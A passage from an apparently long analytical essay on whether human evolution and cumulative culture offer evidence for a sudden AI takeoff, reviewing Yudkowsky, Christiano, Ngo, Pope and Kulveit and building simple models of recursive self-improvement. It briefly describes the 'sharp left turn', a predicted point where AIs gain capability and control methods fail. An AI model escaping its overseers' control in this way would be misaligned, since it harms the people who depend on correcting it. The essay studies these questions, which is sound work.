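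For knowledge to accumulate, individuals have to learn from others what they could not easily have discovered alone. Lewis Dean and colleagues (2012) tested this with a puzzle box that had three stages, each building on the one before and giving a better reward. They gave it to groups of three- and four-year-old children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached the last stage. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached it after 30 hours with the box, and no capuchin did after 53. The children taught each other, copied each other and shared rewards, which the other animals hardly did.

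Chimpanzees did better in a more recent experiment. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) gave two groups, 66 animals in all, a box that released food if a chimpanzee pulled out a drawer, held it open and put a ball inside. No chimpanzee solved it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the skill. This is good evidence that chimpanzees can learn from each other a skill they had failed to invent. But the researchers designed the solution, and the chimpanzees didn't improve on it, so the experiment demonstrates only one requirement for cumulative culture.

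Evidence from the wild also makes the difference look less absolute. Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues (2024) compared genetic signs of recent migration between chimpanzee populations with the behaviours those populations share. They found that migration helps explain where the most complex tool use occurs, and suggest that a few of these techniques accumulated as groups exchanged them. If they are right, our ancestors started with some capacity to accumulate culture, though chimpanzees have accumulated far less knowledge than humans.

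It is unclear whether an inability to pass on knowledge held other animals back. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* argues that animals have many ways of passing information to their young besides genes, including imitation. It cites mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey acts and when it sees another perform the same action, and which make up about 10 percent of the neurons in two regions of the monkey's brain. It concludes that a large gain from better transmission would probably not have gone unused for so long. Mirror neurons are weak evidence for this conclusion, because recognizing a familiar action is much easier than copying a new sequence of steps.

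The essay's other argument is stronger. Culture has shaped human genes for perhaps ten thousand generations, so the traits that distinguish people today may not be the ones that first set them apart. Chihuahuas differ from wolves, but those differences don't explain why people began to domesticate wolves. Likewise, a toddler's skill at learning from others might be a result of cumulative culture rather than its original cause.

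### Can a population forget how to make things?

If culture matters more than brains, a population should be able to lose technology without becoming less intelligent. Henrich argued in 2004 that this happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there. They no longer made bone tools or ate fish, and their toolkit was much simpler than that of people on the mainland.

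In his model, everyone in a generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most people do worse than the person they copy, but a few do better, by luck or experiment. In a larger population, the best learner is likely to be further ahead of the rest. The average skill changes in each generation by

Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

where *N* is the number of learners, *α* is the most common shortfall in copying, and *β* measures how much copies vary. Suppose *α* is nine times *β*. With 100,000 learners, skill rises by about 3.1*β* per generation. With 4,000, it falls by about 0.13*β*. The break-even population is about 4,550.

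In the model, both populations have the same brains, so a difference in technology could arise with no difference in individual ability. But individual ability could also matter. If learners copied slightly better, so that *α* was eight times *β*, the break-even population would be only about 1,670. This 11 percent reduction in the copying shortfall would help as much as a population 2.7 times as large.

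Researchers dispute whether the model explains Tasmania. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the simpler toolkit suited the island, and that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend more on environment than on population. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) criticized the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person, since people in many societies learn mostly from their parents. They also found little archaeological evidence linking toolkits to population size. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) had found such a link among ten societies in Oceania, where larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones, but ten societies are too few to settle the question. Tasmania is a single case with several possible explanations, but it is still a reminder that people can have fewer tools than their ancestors without having worse brains.

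### The cultural brain hypothesis

Culture could also have caused brains to grow. Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2018) developed this idea, which they call the cultural brain hypothesis, in a computer model. In the model, individuals acquire useful knowledge by themselves or from others. Larger brains can hold more knowledge, which improves survival, but they need more energy. Brain size and learning habits evolve over many generations.

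In some runs, populations relied mostly on individual learning and brains stayed small. In others, social learning led to more knowledge, which made larger brains worth having. Larger brains then allowed more knowledge. This required accurate copying, ancestors who were already fairly good at learning alone, an environment with plenty to gain from knowledge, and not too much inequality in reproduction. The model also reproduces some patterns found in living animals, such as links between brain size, group size and the length of childhood.

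These links fit other explanations too, and the model assumes that larger brains hold more knowledge. It shows only that culture could have driven brain growth. In González-Forero's model, by contrast, cooperation made brains smaller. But in both models, large brains are worth having only if there is always more to learn.

The cultural brain hypothesis weakens Yudkowsky's inference from brain growth to better algorithms. Suppose that having more to learn doubles the benefit of a brain of any size. In the earlier model of the best brain size, with α at 0.5, the best size then rises fourfold, as it did when the cost halved, with no improvement in design.

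### Was accumulation a one-time gain?

Yudkowsky works through the objection in a long exchange of arguments and replies. He first replies that communication alone can't explain the gap. He thinks that even if a machine transferred skills directly between chimpanzees' brains, they would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. Human achievement needed both better brains and a way for people to pool their work.

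But pooling may be an advance that a species can make only once. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, calls the gap between humans and chimpanzees a "zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated".

Yudkowsky replies that we may be only 1 percent of the way over this threshold. People have to explain things slowly in words, while AIs might copy whole skills to each other, or run thousands of copies of Einstein that share their thoughts. The counterargument is that the first 1 percent might bring most of the benefit.

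Both positions can be correct, depending on how knowledge accumulates. In one model, each of 100 million people can use all of their own work and a fraction *f* of everyone else's. In another, each generation adds one unit of knowledge and retains a fraction *f* of what it inherited, so the total settles at 1/(1 − *f*). The table compares the two models.

| Fraction passed on | Work available to each person | Knowledge built up over generations |
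|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 million | 1.01 |
| 50% | 50 million | 2 |
| 99% | 99 million | 100 |

Suppose 100 million people each produce one unit of work. Within a generation, pooling the first 1 percent multiplies what is available to each person by about a million, and pooling the rest multiplies it by only another 99. This matches Yudkowsky's own illustration of the counter-reply. A thousand people who pool 1 percent have about 11 units each, more than any of 100 million who pool nothing. But a thousand who pool everything have only 1,000 units each, far fewer than the million or so available to each of 100 million who pool 1 percent.

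If each generation adds the same amount of knowledge, the total a species can accumulate depends on the share each generation passes on to the next. Raising that share from zero to 1 percent barely increases the total. Raising it from 50 to 99 percent multiplies the total by 50, and raising it to 99.9 percent would multiply it by another ten. A species could therefore be well past the point where it began to accumulate knowledge and still have most of the gains ahead of it.

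Yudkowsky asks why, if speech or writing was the one important threshold, printing seemed to bring returns well above either. The generational model allows for this. Suppose that speech and writing raised the fraction retained from zero to 90 percent, which multiplies the total by ten. If printing then raised it to 99.5 percent, the total would eventually be another 20 times as large. In the pooling model, going from 1 percent to 99.5 percent would multiply the total by only about 100, compared with a million for the first step.

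Nobody knows how much of later progress to credit to printing. People in China were using movable type in the eleventh century, but no industrial revolution followed. Europe began to industrialize some three centuries after Gutenberg, when its population and trade had also grown. Hanson attributes industry to networks of specialists that required a large enough economy, and this could explain much of the same progress. Printing is still evidence against the idea that people gained everything accumulation had to offer when they learned to talk, but we can't tell from it how much is left to gain.

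Yudkowsky considers a similar threshold for general intelligence. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, any mind at the human level can understand anything that can be understood, so greater intelligence brings no new kinds of thought. The idea resembles the result that a simple computer with enough time and memory can run any program that a more complex one can. Yudkowsky replies that a person who can't understand linear algebra could in principle simulate John von Neumann with pencil and paper, given unlimited time, and still not understand linear algebra, because being able to follow the steps is different from having a brain that can represent the idea.

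He therefore finds it less plausible that humans have fully crossed a threshold of generality than that they have fully crossed one of communication. He accepts that hominins crossed important thresholds, but doubts that such a young species is 99 percent of the way over them rather than 10 percent or 0.03 percent. He also points out that every improvement happens only once in some sense, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice. His list of abilities people lack, such as rewriting their own code or expanding onto new hardware, makes it reasonable to expect further thresholds, but it doesn't show that crossing one of them would bring as large a gain as language did.

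### Which version defeats the inference about brains?

The objection combines three claims with different consequences: that individual ability made no difference, that culture caused brains to grow, and that culture produced most of the gap in achievement.

The inference about cognitive design requires that individual ability make some difference. It almost certainly does, because apes who grow up among people don't acquire human culture. In the late 1940s, Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home. After years of training she could say only about four words, partly because she had difficulty making the sounds. Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to communicate with symbols on a keyboard, understood far more. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues (1993) gave him 660 spoken requests, and he carried out 72 percent correctly, compared with 66 percent for a two-year-old girl.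 But children soon produce long sentences, while Kanzi mostly produced one or two symbols at a time. Individual ability also matters in Henrich's theory, which gives larger brains an important role in learning from others.

If culture caused brains to grow, the inference still partly holds. Culture would then be a source of selection pressure, which could still have produced better brains. But we could no longer treat larger brains as a sign of better algorithms. The pressure would also probably have risen as knowledge accumulated, which makes it harder to rule out diminishing returns, as any rise in selection pressure would.

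If culture produced most of the gap in achievement, we can't use human achievements to measure the return on better brains. The next table uses the generational model again, with an invented history in which individuals get better at retaining what others teach them. We assume that each improvement took the same amount of selection.

| Fraction retained | Improvement | Knowledge built up | Increase |
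|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | | 1.7 | |
| 70% | 30 points | 3.3 | twofold |
| 90% | 20 points | 10 | threefold |
| 99% | 9 points | 100 | tenfold |

Each improvement in how much a person retains is smaller than the last, so returns on selection diminish by that measure. But progress accelerates when measured by what the population knows, so someone who judged brains by technology would conclude that selection was bringing increasing returns. As with brain volume, the choice of scale matters. Progress also accelerates when measured by how much each generation forgets, which falls by half, then by two thirds, then by nine tenths.

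This third claim is the most plausible of the three, and it means the Moon landing is not evidence about the shape of the return curve. But it does not show that returns on cognitive design diminished, because brains that improved at a steady or accelerating rate could have produced the same technological record. There is also still evidence that human brains are better than those of other apes, at least at language and learning from others. Step 4 is therefore partly right, but neither brain size nor human achievement shows how much selection each improvement in design required.

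## Was evolution selecting for the abilities that made humans dominant?

If culture produced most of the gap between human and chimpanzee achievements, we still have to explain why chimpanzees, who had just as long, developed so little culture. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) describes an "intuitively compelling" inference that because humans became far more capable within a few million years of splitting from chimpanzees, AIs may also make a sudden leap. Yudkowsky's 2013 argument requires only that returns don't fall steeply, but he also defends the idea of a leap.

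The best-known reply comes from Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argues that apes were bad at science and technology because natural selection had never favoured either, so humans' success did not follow millions of years of failed attempts. Issawiki's *Changing selection pressures argument* credits Ngo with naming the argument in 2020.

### Christiano's argument

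Making technology and building up knowledge have little to do with whether a chimpanzee survives and reproduces. There must be some overlap, or humans would never have evolved. But Christiano thinks the overlap is small enough that simple changes might make chimpanzees much better at technology, science or culture. Selection would have favored those changes only weakly.

Evolution could go a long time without making such changes, because selection has no foresight and acts on individuals, while most of the benefit of shared knowledge goes to the group. Someone who teaches a neighbour to build a better trap may gain almost nothing, even if the design helps feed the group for centuries.

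As animals and their surroundings change, a skill that hardly affected reproduction can start to affect it a great deal. Christiano argues that this happened to our ancestors, who then improved quickly at something evolution had barely selected for. He expects steady progress in whatever a process selects for, and thinks sudden jumps are common in everything else.

AI developers want useful systems from the start. If a simple change would make an AI much more useful, they have a reason to make it early, while the AI is still weak and the gain is modest. Christiano therefore expects AI's usefulness to rise without a jump like the one humans made.

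Christiano still expects very fast change. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss AI research that doubles in speed after twelve months, then after six, then after three. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, all of them together would take less than two years. They agree that progress could accelerate enormously, but disagree about whether weaker systems will have transformed the economy before that happens.

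Christiano also argues that his explanation limits how much we can learn from the human case. Suppose there is a probability *q* that evolution neglected these abilities as he describes, and that this neglect would have led to a human leap whether intelligence normally improves smoothly or in leaps. Then the leap had a probability of at least *q* even if intelligence normally improves smoothly, so observing it can multiply the odds that intelligence improves in leaps by at most 1/*q*. Someone who initially thinks leaps are 20 percent likely and sets *q* at 0.5 can reach at most 33 percent. With *q* at 0.1, the limit is 71 percent. Yudkowsky replies that theories which explain away an awkward example often have a low prior probability, so he would presumably choose a low *q*.

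### A new target is different from stronger selection

The strength of selection pressure and the target of that pressure can change independently. A change of target can produce a leap even if total pressure stays constant and returns diminish.

Suppose a species undergoes 100 units of selection at a constant rate, and each of its abilities equals the square root of the selection on that ability. The first 90 units all act on foraging and raise it from zero to about 9.5. The last ten act on learning from others and raise it from zero to about 3.2, whereas another ten units on foraging would have added only about 0.5. Someone who measured only learning from others would see no progress for the first 90% of the period and then a sudden rise, even though both abilities had diminishing returns to selection.

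This is a problem for the inference from the human leap, and also for step 3 of Yudkowsky's argument, which treats cognition as a single ability with a single return curve. Selection could have improved one neglected ability after another, producing the easy early gains in each. Overall cognition might then have improved at a steady pace even though returns diminished sharply in each ability. That could continue only while neglected abilities remained.

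### Could apes have acquired culture sooner?

Ngo tests Christiano's argument by asking whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. He gives "yes" a probability of 50 percent for the first question and 30 percent for the second, and stresses that both figures are very rough.

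Ngo thinks chimpanzees already have fairly good general and social skills. They lack cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. Parrots can form words, yet no parrot species has even a simple language, so throat shape can't fully explain why chimpanzees lack language. Ngo considers three other explanations and estimates how likely each is to be the most important.

| Why other animals lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's estimate | What it would suggest about AI |
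|---|---|---|
| The skills are of little use without near-human general and social skills | 40% | Their value could rise abruptly even if developers pursue them |
| Selection doesn't directly favour the skills | 45% | Developers who do pursue them might avoid a leap |
| The skills are too complex to evolve without near-human general and social skills | 15% | AIs could gain them quickly once they have the skills these depend on |

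The case for "little use" draws on work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on how accurately animals copy one another. If the chance of copying a skill correctly rises from 90 to 95 percent, the skill passes through twice as many learners on average before one copies it incorrectly. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more valuable. Ngo adds that culture may be more valuable in larger groups.

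A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others. Catching a fish, for example, is easier to copy than building a house. A species might therefore become able to pass on different skills at different times, and the number it can pass on might rise smoothly. Ngo agreed that the copying argument was not conclusive, but thought copying accuracy would matter more where some skills depend on others.

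Christiano's argument fits best with the idea that selection doesn't directly favour culture. A better speaker gains little if nobody understands, and a listener risks being deceived. Someone who shares useful information may get nothing in return. Ngo doubts that these obstacles are decisive, because animals have evolved other kinds of helping, often starting among relatives. He still gives this explanation the highest probability, since he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

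The commenters disagreed on which answer to Ngo's question about animals would support a fast takeoff. One thought "no" would, because it would mean humans had crossed a real threshold that AIs might cross too. He multiplied Ngo's two "yes" probabilities, 0.5 and 0.3, to get a 15 percent chance that Christiano's reply works, leaving 85 percent for Yudkowsky. Another thought "yes" would, because if simple changes can greatly improve an ape, they might do the same for an AI.

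Both readings make sense, because a simple change leads to a leap only if people find it late. Christiano's reply holds only if the neglected changes were available to apes and if developers find the equivalent changes early. The 85 percent figure is also based on treating Ngo's two answers as independent, although he said he found it hard to define either question without assuming something about the other.

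A commenter, Rohin, pointed out that in one sense simple changes to apes must have existed, because humans evolved. Ngo replied that he meant changes that perhaps 100,000 years of moderate selection for early forms of culture could produce. He imagined breeding monkeys for progress towards a technological civilization, and asked whether they would get there more smoothly than our ancestors did. Rohin thought they would if the breeder could also reward early signs of intelligence and culture, while Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking they would not.

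Rohin and Ngo also disagreed over whether evolution had made an oversight. Rohin compared evolution to a student who studies physics for years and later picks up abstract algebra very quickly. Nobody would say that the student had been studying algebra badly, because he had been studying physics. Ngo replied that culture eventually helped our ancestors reproduce, so we can equally well say that evolution pursued reproduction badly.

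Much of this disagreement is about wording, but Rohin also asked whether a monkey with slightly more culture would have more children. That depends on the skill. A monkey better at learning from others benefits immediately, while one better at teaching may help only its neighbours. In the puzzle-box experiment described earlier, the children taught one another and shared rewards, while the chimpanzees hardly did either. That fits Christiano's view that passing on knowledge had little reproductive value, though it doesn't show that a small genetic change would have been enough to fix the problem.

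### Could AI developers overlook something as important?

Even if Christiano is right about apes, AI developers might also neglect something important, as evolution did. Ngo gives the example of neural networks, which much of the field dismissed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized an early version in their book *Perceptrons*. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could help chimpanzees.

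Christiano could answer that overlooked ideas rarely cause large jumps in other technologies. Ngo thinks AI may be different because computing power keeps growing while people look for ideas. If ideas and computing power multiply each other's effects, an idea adds more when it is discovered later. An idea that doubles performance adds ten points to a system that scores ten, but a thousand points to one that scores a thousand. If ideas and computing power can replace each other, growth in computing power would smooth out the effects of uneven discoveries. Ngo tentatively thinks that ideas and computing power increasingly multiply each other's effects.

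He gives two other reasons for expecting surprises. First, developers leave the details of a neural network to a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers. People understand little of what those numbers do, which makes it easier to miss an important idea. Second, developers may be unable to specify the ability they want. They could instead train a system on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that broader intelligence follows, much as evolution selected for reproduction and produced people capable of science.

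Rohin found it odd to expect more sudden advances from less capable researchers, since deep understanding can also produce them, as it did with nuclear weapons. Ngo answered that researchers can be clever enough to find a powerful idea and still spend years looking in the wrong place.

Ngo also mentions a point in Christiano's favour. An animal has to do everything it needs to survive, whereas people can fill the gaps in what an AI can do. A system that writes half a program correctly may save a programmer time. An AI's economic value can therefore rise gradually even if it gains one ability late. This is much less reassuring for tasks where people can't help, or where the missing ability is the one that would let the AI work alone.

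### Yudkowsky's answer in 2021

Yudkowsky, who replied to *Takeoff Speeds* and then debated Christiano, accepts that evolution was not trying to produce scientists, and that progress should look "at least somewhat different" when people pursue general ability on purpose. But he thinks chimpanzees fail at technology because their intelligence lacks generality. Building a nuclear plant requires chemistry, metallurgy and many other skills that no animal's ancestors needed. Selection for tasks such as making handaxes and outwitting one another gave early humans brains that could eventually learn all of these skills.

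Yudkowsky takes this to show that a small addition to an apelike mind can open up many new fields at once. He argues that the addition can't have been very complicated, because natural selection had time to add relatively few genes. In his view, such designs are possible whatever evolution was selecting for, and AI developers might find one too. He accuses Christiano of noting that circumstances differ and then treating smooth progress as the default, which he considers an argument from ignorance. He thinks Christiano should say what the return curves were for hominins and how they would change for engineers.

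Asking for return curves is fair, but nobody, including Yudkowsky, has measured them. He is right that the existence of humans proves a widely capable design is possible, but it doesn't prove that developers will find one before they have built many narrower systems useful enough to change the economy. His claim that many fields opened up at once also depends partly on achievements that accumulated knowledge made possible more than 200,000 years after our species evolved.

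Christiano had argued that developers would try to build general systems as early as possible, so the first ones would be weak. Yudkowsky calls this "very plausibly true" and expects general AI to arrive before anyone tries to build something as complicated as a chimpanzee's brain. But he denies that weak first systems guarantee gradual improvement, since a company could soon run the same design on a hundred times as much computing power.

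Christiano answers that he expects large jumps where few people have tried, because the easy improvements are still available. He attributes much of the jump in the quality of Go programs to a large laboratory, DeepMind, taking over from individual programmers. By the time AI can transform the world, he expects companies to have invested perhaps trillions of dollars in it, which would make it hard for anyone to get far ahead. He also says that if one system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month.

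Yudkowsky replies that investors can spend heavily on a field and still miss the important path. Many companies were investing in software when a small team built AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and general spending on transport did not produce the Wright brothers' aeroplane. He accepts that AI might become an industry in which everyone sees the right direction, but asks how Christiano could know this in advance. The dispute is now about Ngo's question of whether developers will overlook something, and no longer about evolution.

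### Pope on knowledge that dies with its owner

Quintin Pope (2023) explains the human leap differently in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when AIs suddenly become much more generally capable and the methods for controlling them fail.) Christiano attributes the leap to selection beginning to favour different abilities, while Pope emphasizes that animals had always learned a great deal during their lives and lost nearly all of it when they died.

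To estimate how much learning was being lost, he assumes that a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, or about 1.2 billion in a generation, while evolution makes one change to the population's genes. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the shared culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. On this account, individual brains had been improving smoothly all along, and the leap came when their learning began to accumulate.

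The calculation assumes that one update in one brain is worth at least as much as one generation of selection on a whole population, and Pope thinks it is probably worth more. Nobody has a common unit for comparing the two, so the figure of 100,000 is only an illustration. The direction of the difference is much more certain, because technology has changed enormously over the last 10,000 years while brains have not grown.

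Pope argues that AI training contains no comparable waste. Developers put most of their computing power into one large model, rather than training billions of small ones and deleting each after keeping only a slight change to the recipe. They usually train each new model from scratch, but with much more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11 percent as much as the newest. Recovering all of that work would be a modest gain compared with what humans gained from culture.

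He still thinks a fast takeoff is possible. AIs could speed up AI research, or gather new training data much faster than human scientists can. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human leap, because neither would suddenly introduce a form of learning many thousands of times faster than earlier ones. We would also have to judge both processes from evidence about AI, since evolution included nothing similar.

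### Kulveit's doubts about the origin of culture

In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a response to Pope, Jan Kulveit mainly objects that animals already had ways to pass on what they learned, so a lack of capacity may not have been what held them back. Pope replied that those channels were already full. He said each generation got a fixed head start from its parents, but the total passed on didn't keep growing. Kulveit doubted this, because monkeys seem able to learn far more from watching others than they do.

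Kulveit suggests that humans may have gained something more like new software. Telephone lines carried only voices until people attached modems, which let the same wires carry much more information. Symbolic language might similarly have let our ancestors make better use of channels they already had. Kulveit also imagines a world in which repeating a particular string of 128 bits gives an ape a magical advantage. Even apes with plenty of capacity to pass the string on would lack the advantage until one of them stumbled on the string, and then the change would be sudden.

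He also questions whether AI training is as free of waste as Pope thinks. In 2023, if a user explained something new to GPT-4, the model could not recall it in a new conversation, whereas a person usually could. If AIs work out useful things in millions of conversations and then lose them, they are in roughly the position Pope describes for animals, though developers can save the conversations and train later models on them.

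Pope's conclusion holds only if we know what caused the human leap and know that AI development has nothing like it. Kulveit denies that we know the cause, and he is equally sceptical of people who use human evolution to argue confidently for a sudden leap in AI. He seems right. Christiano and Pope both offer plausible explanations of the human leap that don't require any sudden improvement in individual minds. These explanations substantially weaken the human case as evidence for a leap in AI, but they are not evidence that AI progress will be smooth.

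### What developers have selected for

The history of language models partly supports both Christiano and Ngo. Developers first train these models to predict text rather than to be useful. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, picked up abilities such as translation and simple arithmetic without separate training for each. Christiano had allowed for this, writing that neglected abilities can improve suddenly within a training process, but he did not expect this across the whole field. Once developers noticed the new abilities, they tested for them and worked to improve them.

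Since then, developers have also made much more use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, such as a program that passes its tests. This is closer to the direct selection for usefulness that Christiano assumed. It works best where a computer can check the answer, so Ngo's concern about measurable tasks still applies. Choosing a promising research question is harder to reward, because the value of the answer may not be clear for years.

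We can now check one forecast from the 2021 debate. Christiano expected weak coding assistants, followed by slightly better ones, to speed up programming considerably long before any takeoff was over. Programmers have since adopted such tools widely, over many successive releases. But Yudkowsky had said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. The outcome supports Christiano's forecast but doesn't count much against Yudkowsky.

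## Why natural selection is not a reinvestment loop

A *Homo erectus* who was cleverer than her parents could make a better handaxe, but she couldn't use that intelligence to redesign her own brain or her children's. Brains still improved through mutation and selection, which worked the same way however intelligent the hominins were. Hominin history can therefore provide evidence about the return curve, but it includes no case of a mind redesigning itself.

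Yudkowsky himself makes this point, noting that *Homo erectus* did not apply its intelligence to later changes in its DNA. Years earlier, in *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, a mailing-list reply to the AI researcher Eric Baum, Yudkowsky (2006) had defended his distinction between weakly and strongly self-improving processes. He classed hominin evolution and human culture as weakly self-improving, meaning that the improver stays roughly constant while the thing it works on gets better. In a strongly self-improving process, each improvement also makes the improver better.

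Baum saw no real difference, because he thought evolution also gets better at evolving, for example by finding useful components that it can recombine. Yudkowsky replied by inviting him to try thinking his neurons into running at 200 megahertz instead of 200 hertz. Baum may well be right that such components make later improvements easier to find, but they wouldn't let a cleverer hominin produce better mutations than a stupid one.

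### Folding in the return curve

Yudkowsky uses folding in to get from a constant improver to one that improves itself. Let *C* be cumulative design effort, whether from selection or engineering, and let ability be *I* = *C*^*a*. As before, returns diminish if *a* is below 1 and increase if *a* is above 1. If *C* starts at 1 and effort arrives from outside at a constant rate of one unit per unit of time, ability at time *t* is (1 + *t*)^*a*.

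Now keep the same curve but let the mind supply the effort, at a rate of

d*C*/d*t* = *I*^*b*

The exponent *b* describes how much more design work an abler mind does in a given time. If *b* is 0, ability makes no difference. If *b* is 1, a mind twice as able does twice as much. Substituting *C*^*a* for *I* gives d*C*/d*t* = *C*^(*ab*), and the solution is

*C* = (1 + (1 − *ab*)*t*)^(1/(1−*ab*))

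except when *ab* = 1, where *C* = *e*^*t*. Raising *C* to the power *a* gives ability. If *ab* is below 1, ability grows as a power of time. If *ab* is exactly 1, it grows exponentially. If *ab* is above 1, it becomes infinite when *t* reaches 1/(*ab* − 1).

The table sets *b* at 1 and compares the two cases. Both start with the same ability and the same rate of design work.

| *a* | Ability with constant outside effort | At *t* = 10 | Ability when the mind supplies the effort | At *t* = 10 |
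|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + *t*)^0.5 | 3.3 | 1 + *t*/2 | 6 |
| 0.75 | (1 + *t*)^0.75 | 6.0 | (1 + *t*/4)^3 | 43 |
| 1 | 1 + *t* | 11 | *e*^*t* | 22,026 |
| 1.5 | (1 + *t*)^1.5 | 36 | 1/(1 − *t*/2)^3 | infinite at *t* = 2 |

Folding in speeds up growth in every row, even where returns diminish. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another of his posts from the 2008 debate, that the folded version would be slower than the original if returns were sublinear. The first two rows are counterexamples. His remark is true only while the mind does less design work than the outside process it replaced.

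No real system will become infinitely able, so the last row can't be taken literally. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord points out that improvement comes in rounds, and that each round takes time, which he calls the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, ability stays finite at every date, however steep the returns. For example, if each round adds the square of current ability, ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, which is extremely fast growth but never infinite. Ability can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time keeps shrinking towards zero quickly enough. We should therefore read the last row as growth that is faster than exponential until the generation time can't get much shorter or ability runs into some other limit.

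### Why the return curve is not enough

In the table, whether an explosion occurs depends only on whether returns diminish, because *b* is 1 in every row. Other values of *b* can reverse the outcome.

| *a* | *b* | *ab* | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (1 + *t*/2)^2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | (1 + *t*/4)^6 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1/(1 − *t*/2), infinite at *t* = 2 |

Returns are linear or increasing in the first two rows, yet long-run growth is slower than exponential. Returns diminish in the third row, but ability still becomes infinite. So non-diminishing returns are neither sufficient nor necessary for an explosion in this model. Hominin evolution provides no evidence about *b*, because hominins did no design work on their own brains.

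This problem is easy to miss in Yudkowsky's favourite illustration. Suppose computing speed doubles with every eighteen months of the researchers' working time, and the researchers run on the computers. The first doubling takes eighteen months, the next takes nine, the one after that takes four and a half, and all of them together take three years. Here *b* has to be 1 because a researcher who runs twice as fast does twice as much research in a year, assuming, as Yudkowsky does, that laboratory equipment and factories speed up too. Intelligence is different, and he writes in the same post that better-designed minds don't scale the same way as larger or faster ones. He also calls the scenario unrealistic.

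The philosopher Nick Bostrom's model in *Superintelligence*, which Ben Hoffman works through in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, also sets *b* at 1. Bostrom calls the work needed for one more unit of intelligence "recalcitrance". Intelligence grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant, and linearly if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, which is the *a* = 0.5 row of the first table. But the model treats intelligence and the capacity to improve a mind as the same quantity, so it assumes that a mind twice as intelligent works twice as fast on its successor.

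The value of *b* might be lower because a brilliant researcher may still have to wait for an experiment to finish, and a thousand copies of her may all have the same idea. It might also be higher, since she may think of changes that a duller researcher would never have considered.

Hanson correctly objected in the comments that factors can encourage one another in a loop without producing accelerating growth. If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the mind still improves itself, but its ability grows roughly as *t*^(2/3), which slows over time. Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected most AIs to take off.

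Folding in at least reduces the trouble with scales. If we replace ability by its square, *a* doubles and *b* halves, so *ab* stays the same. More generally, Ord points out that if two measures rise without limit together, growth that becomes infinite on one also becomes infinite on the other, even if one is the logarithm of the other. When growth stays finite, its form may depend on the measure, since exponential growth on one scale is linear on the logarithm of that scale.

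### Partial loops in human evolution

What hominins did with their brains could still affect how those brains evolved. One possible loop is the feedback between knowledge and brain size in the cultural brain hypothesis, which could explain the acceleration that Püschel and colleagues found within species. Another is mate choice, since if hominins preferred clever partners and were good at recognizing them, their own intelligence contributed to selection for intelligence.

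Neither mate choice nor culture redesigns the brain intelligently. People can only choose mates from those who already exist, and they can't choose to give their children a better hippocampus. A culture that rewards quick learners makes any variant that helps learning spread faster. It may also feed more people, and a larger population will carry more new mutations. But it doesn't direct those mutations to the parts of the brain that most need improving.

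*Sustained Strong Recursion* proposes testing a loop's strength by how much faster the process would run if what it has produced so far suddenly increased. Researchers who run on computer chips would work 64 times as fast if they received chips from six doublings in the future. Yudkowsky guessed that human engineers who only use such chips would need seventeen months for the next doubling instead of eighteen. A commenter objected that engineers can't design modern chips without simulating them on computers, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had no inside knowledge of the industry.

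If a whole generation of *Homo erectus* had been born with modern brains, their culture would probably have become much richer within a few centuries, and selection for learning might have gotten stronger. But their mutations would have been as random as before, and each round of selection would still have taken a human generation. Their brains might have evolved somewhat faster, but the new brains would not have sped up evolution the way faster chips speed up AI researchers that run on them.

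These loops also have limits that a self-designing machine would not share. The pressure on one trait can't exceed the total strength of selection. The most explosive growth depends on each round being shorter than the last, but the rounds didn't get much shorter, and Isler and van Schaik found that larger-brained mammals generally reproduce more slowly.

Even so, feedback makes it much harder to infer *a* from the past. If selection pressure rose with ability, as *I*^*g*, the equation is the same as before with *g* in place of *b*, so ability grows roughly as *t*^(*a*/(1−*ag*)). The next table assumes that ability grew as *t*^1.5, as in the earlier discussion of rising pressure. It shows the value of *a* that would explain this growth, and what would happen if a machine with *b* = 1 then moved along the same curve.

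| Feedback, *g* | *a* | Growth of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (steady outside pressure) | 1.5 | infinite in finite time |
| 1/3 | 1 | exponential |
| 1 | 0.6 | as *t*^1.5 |

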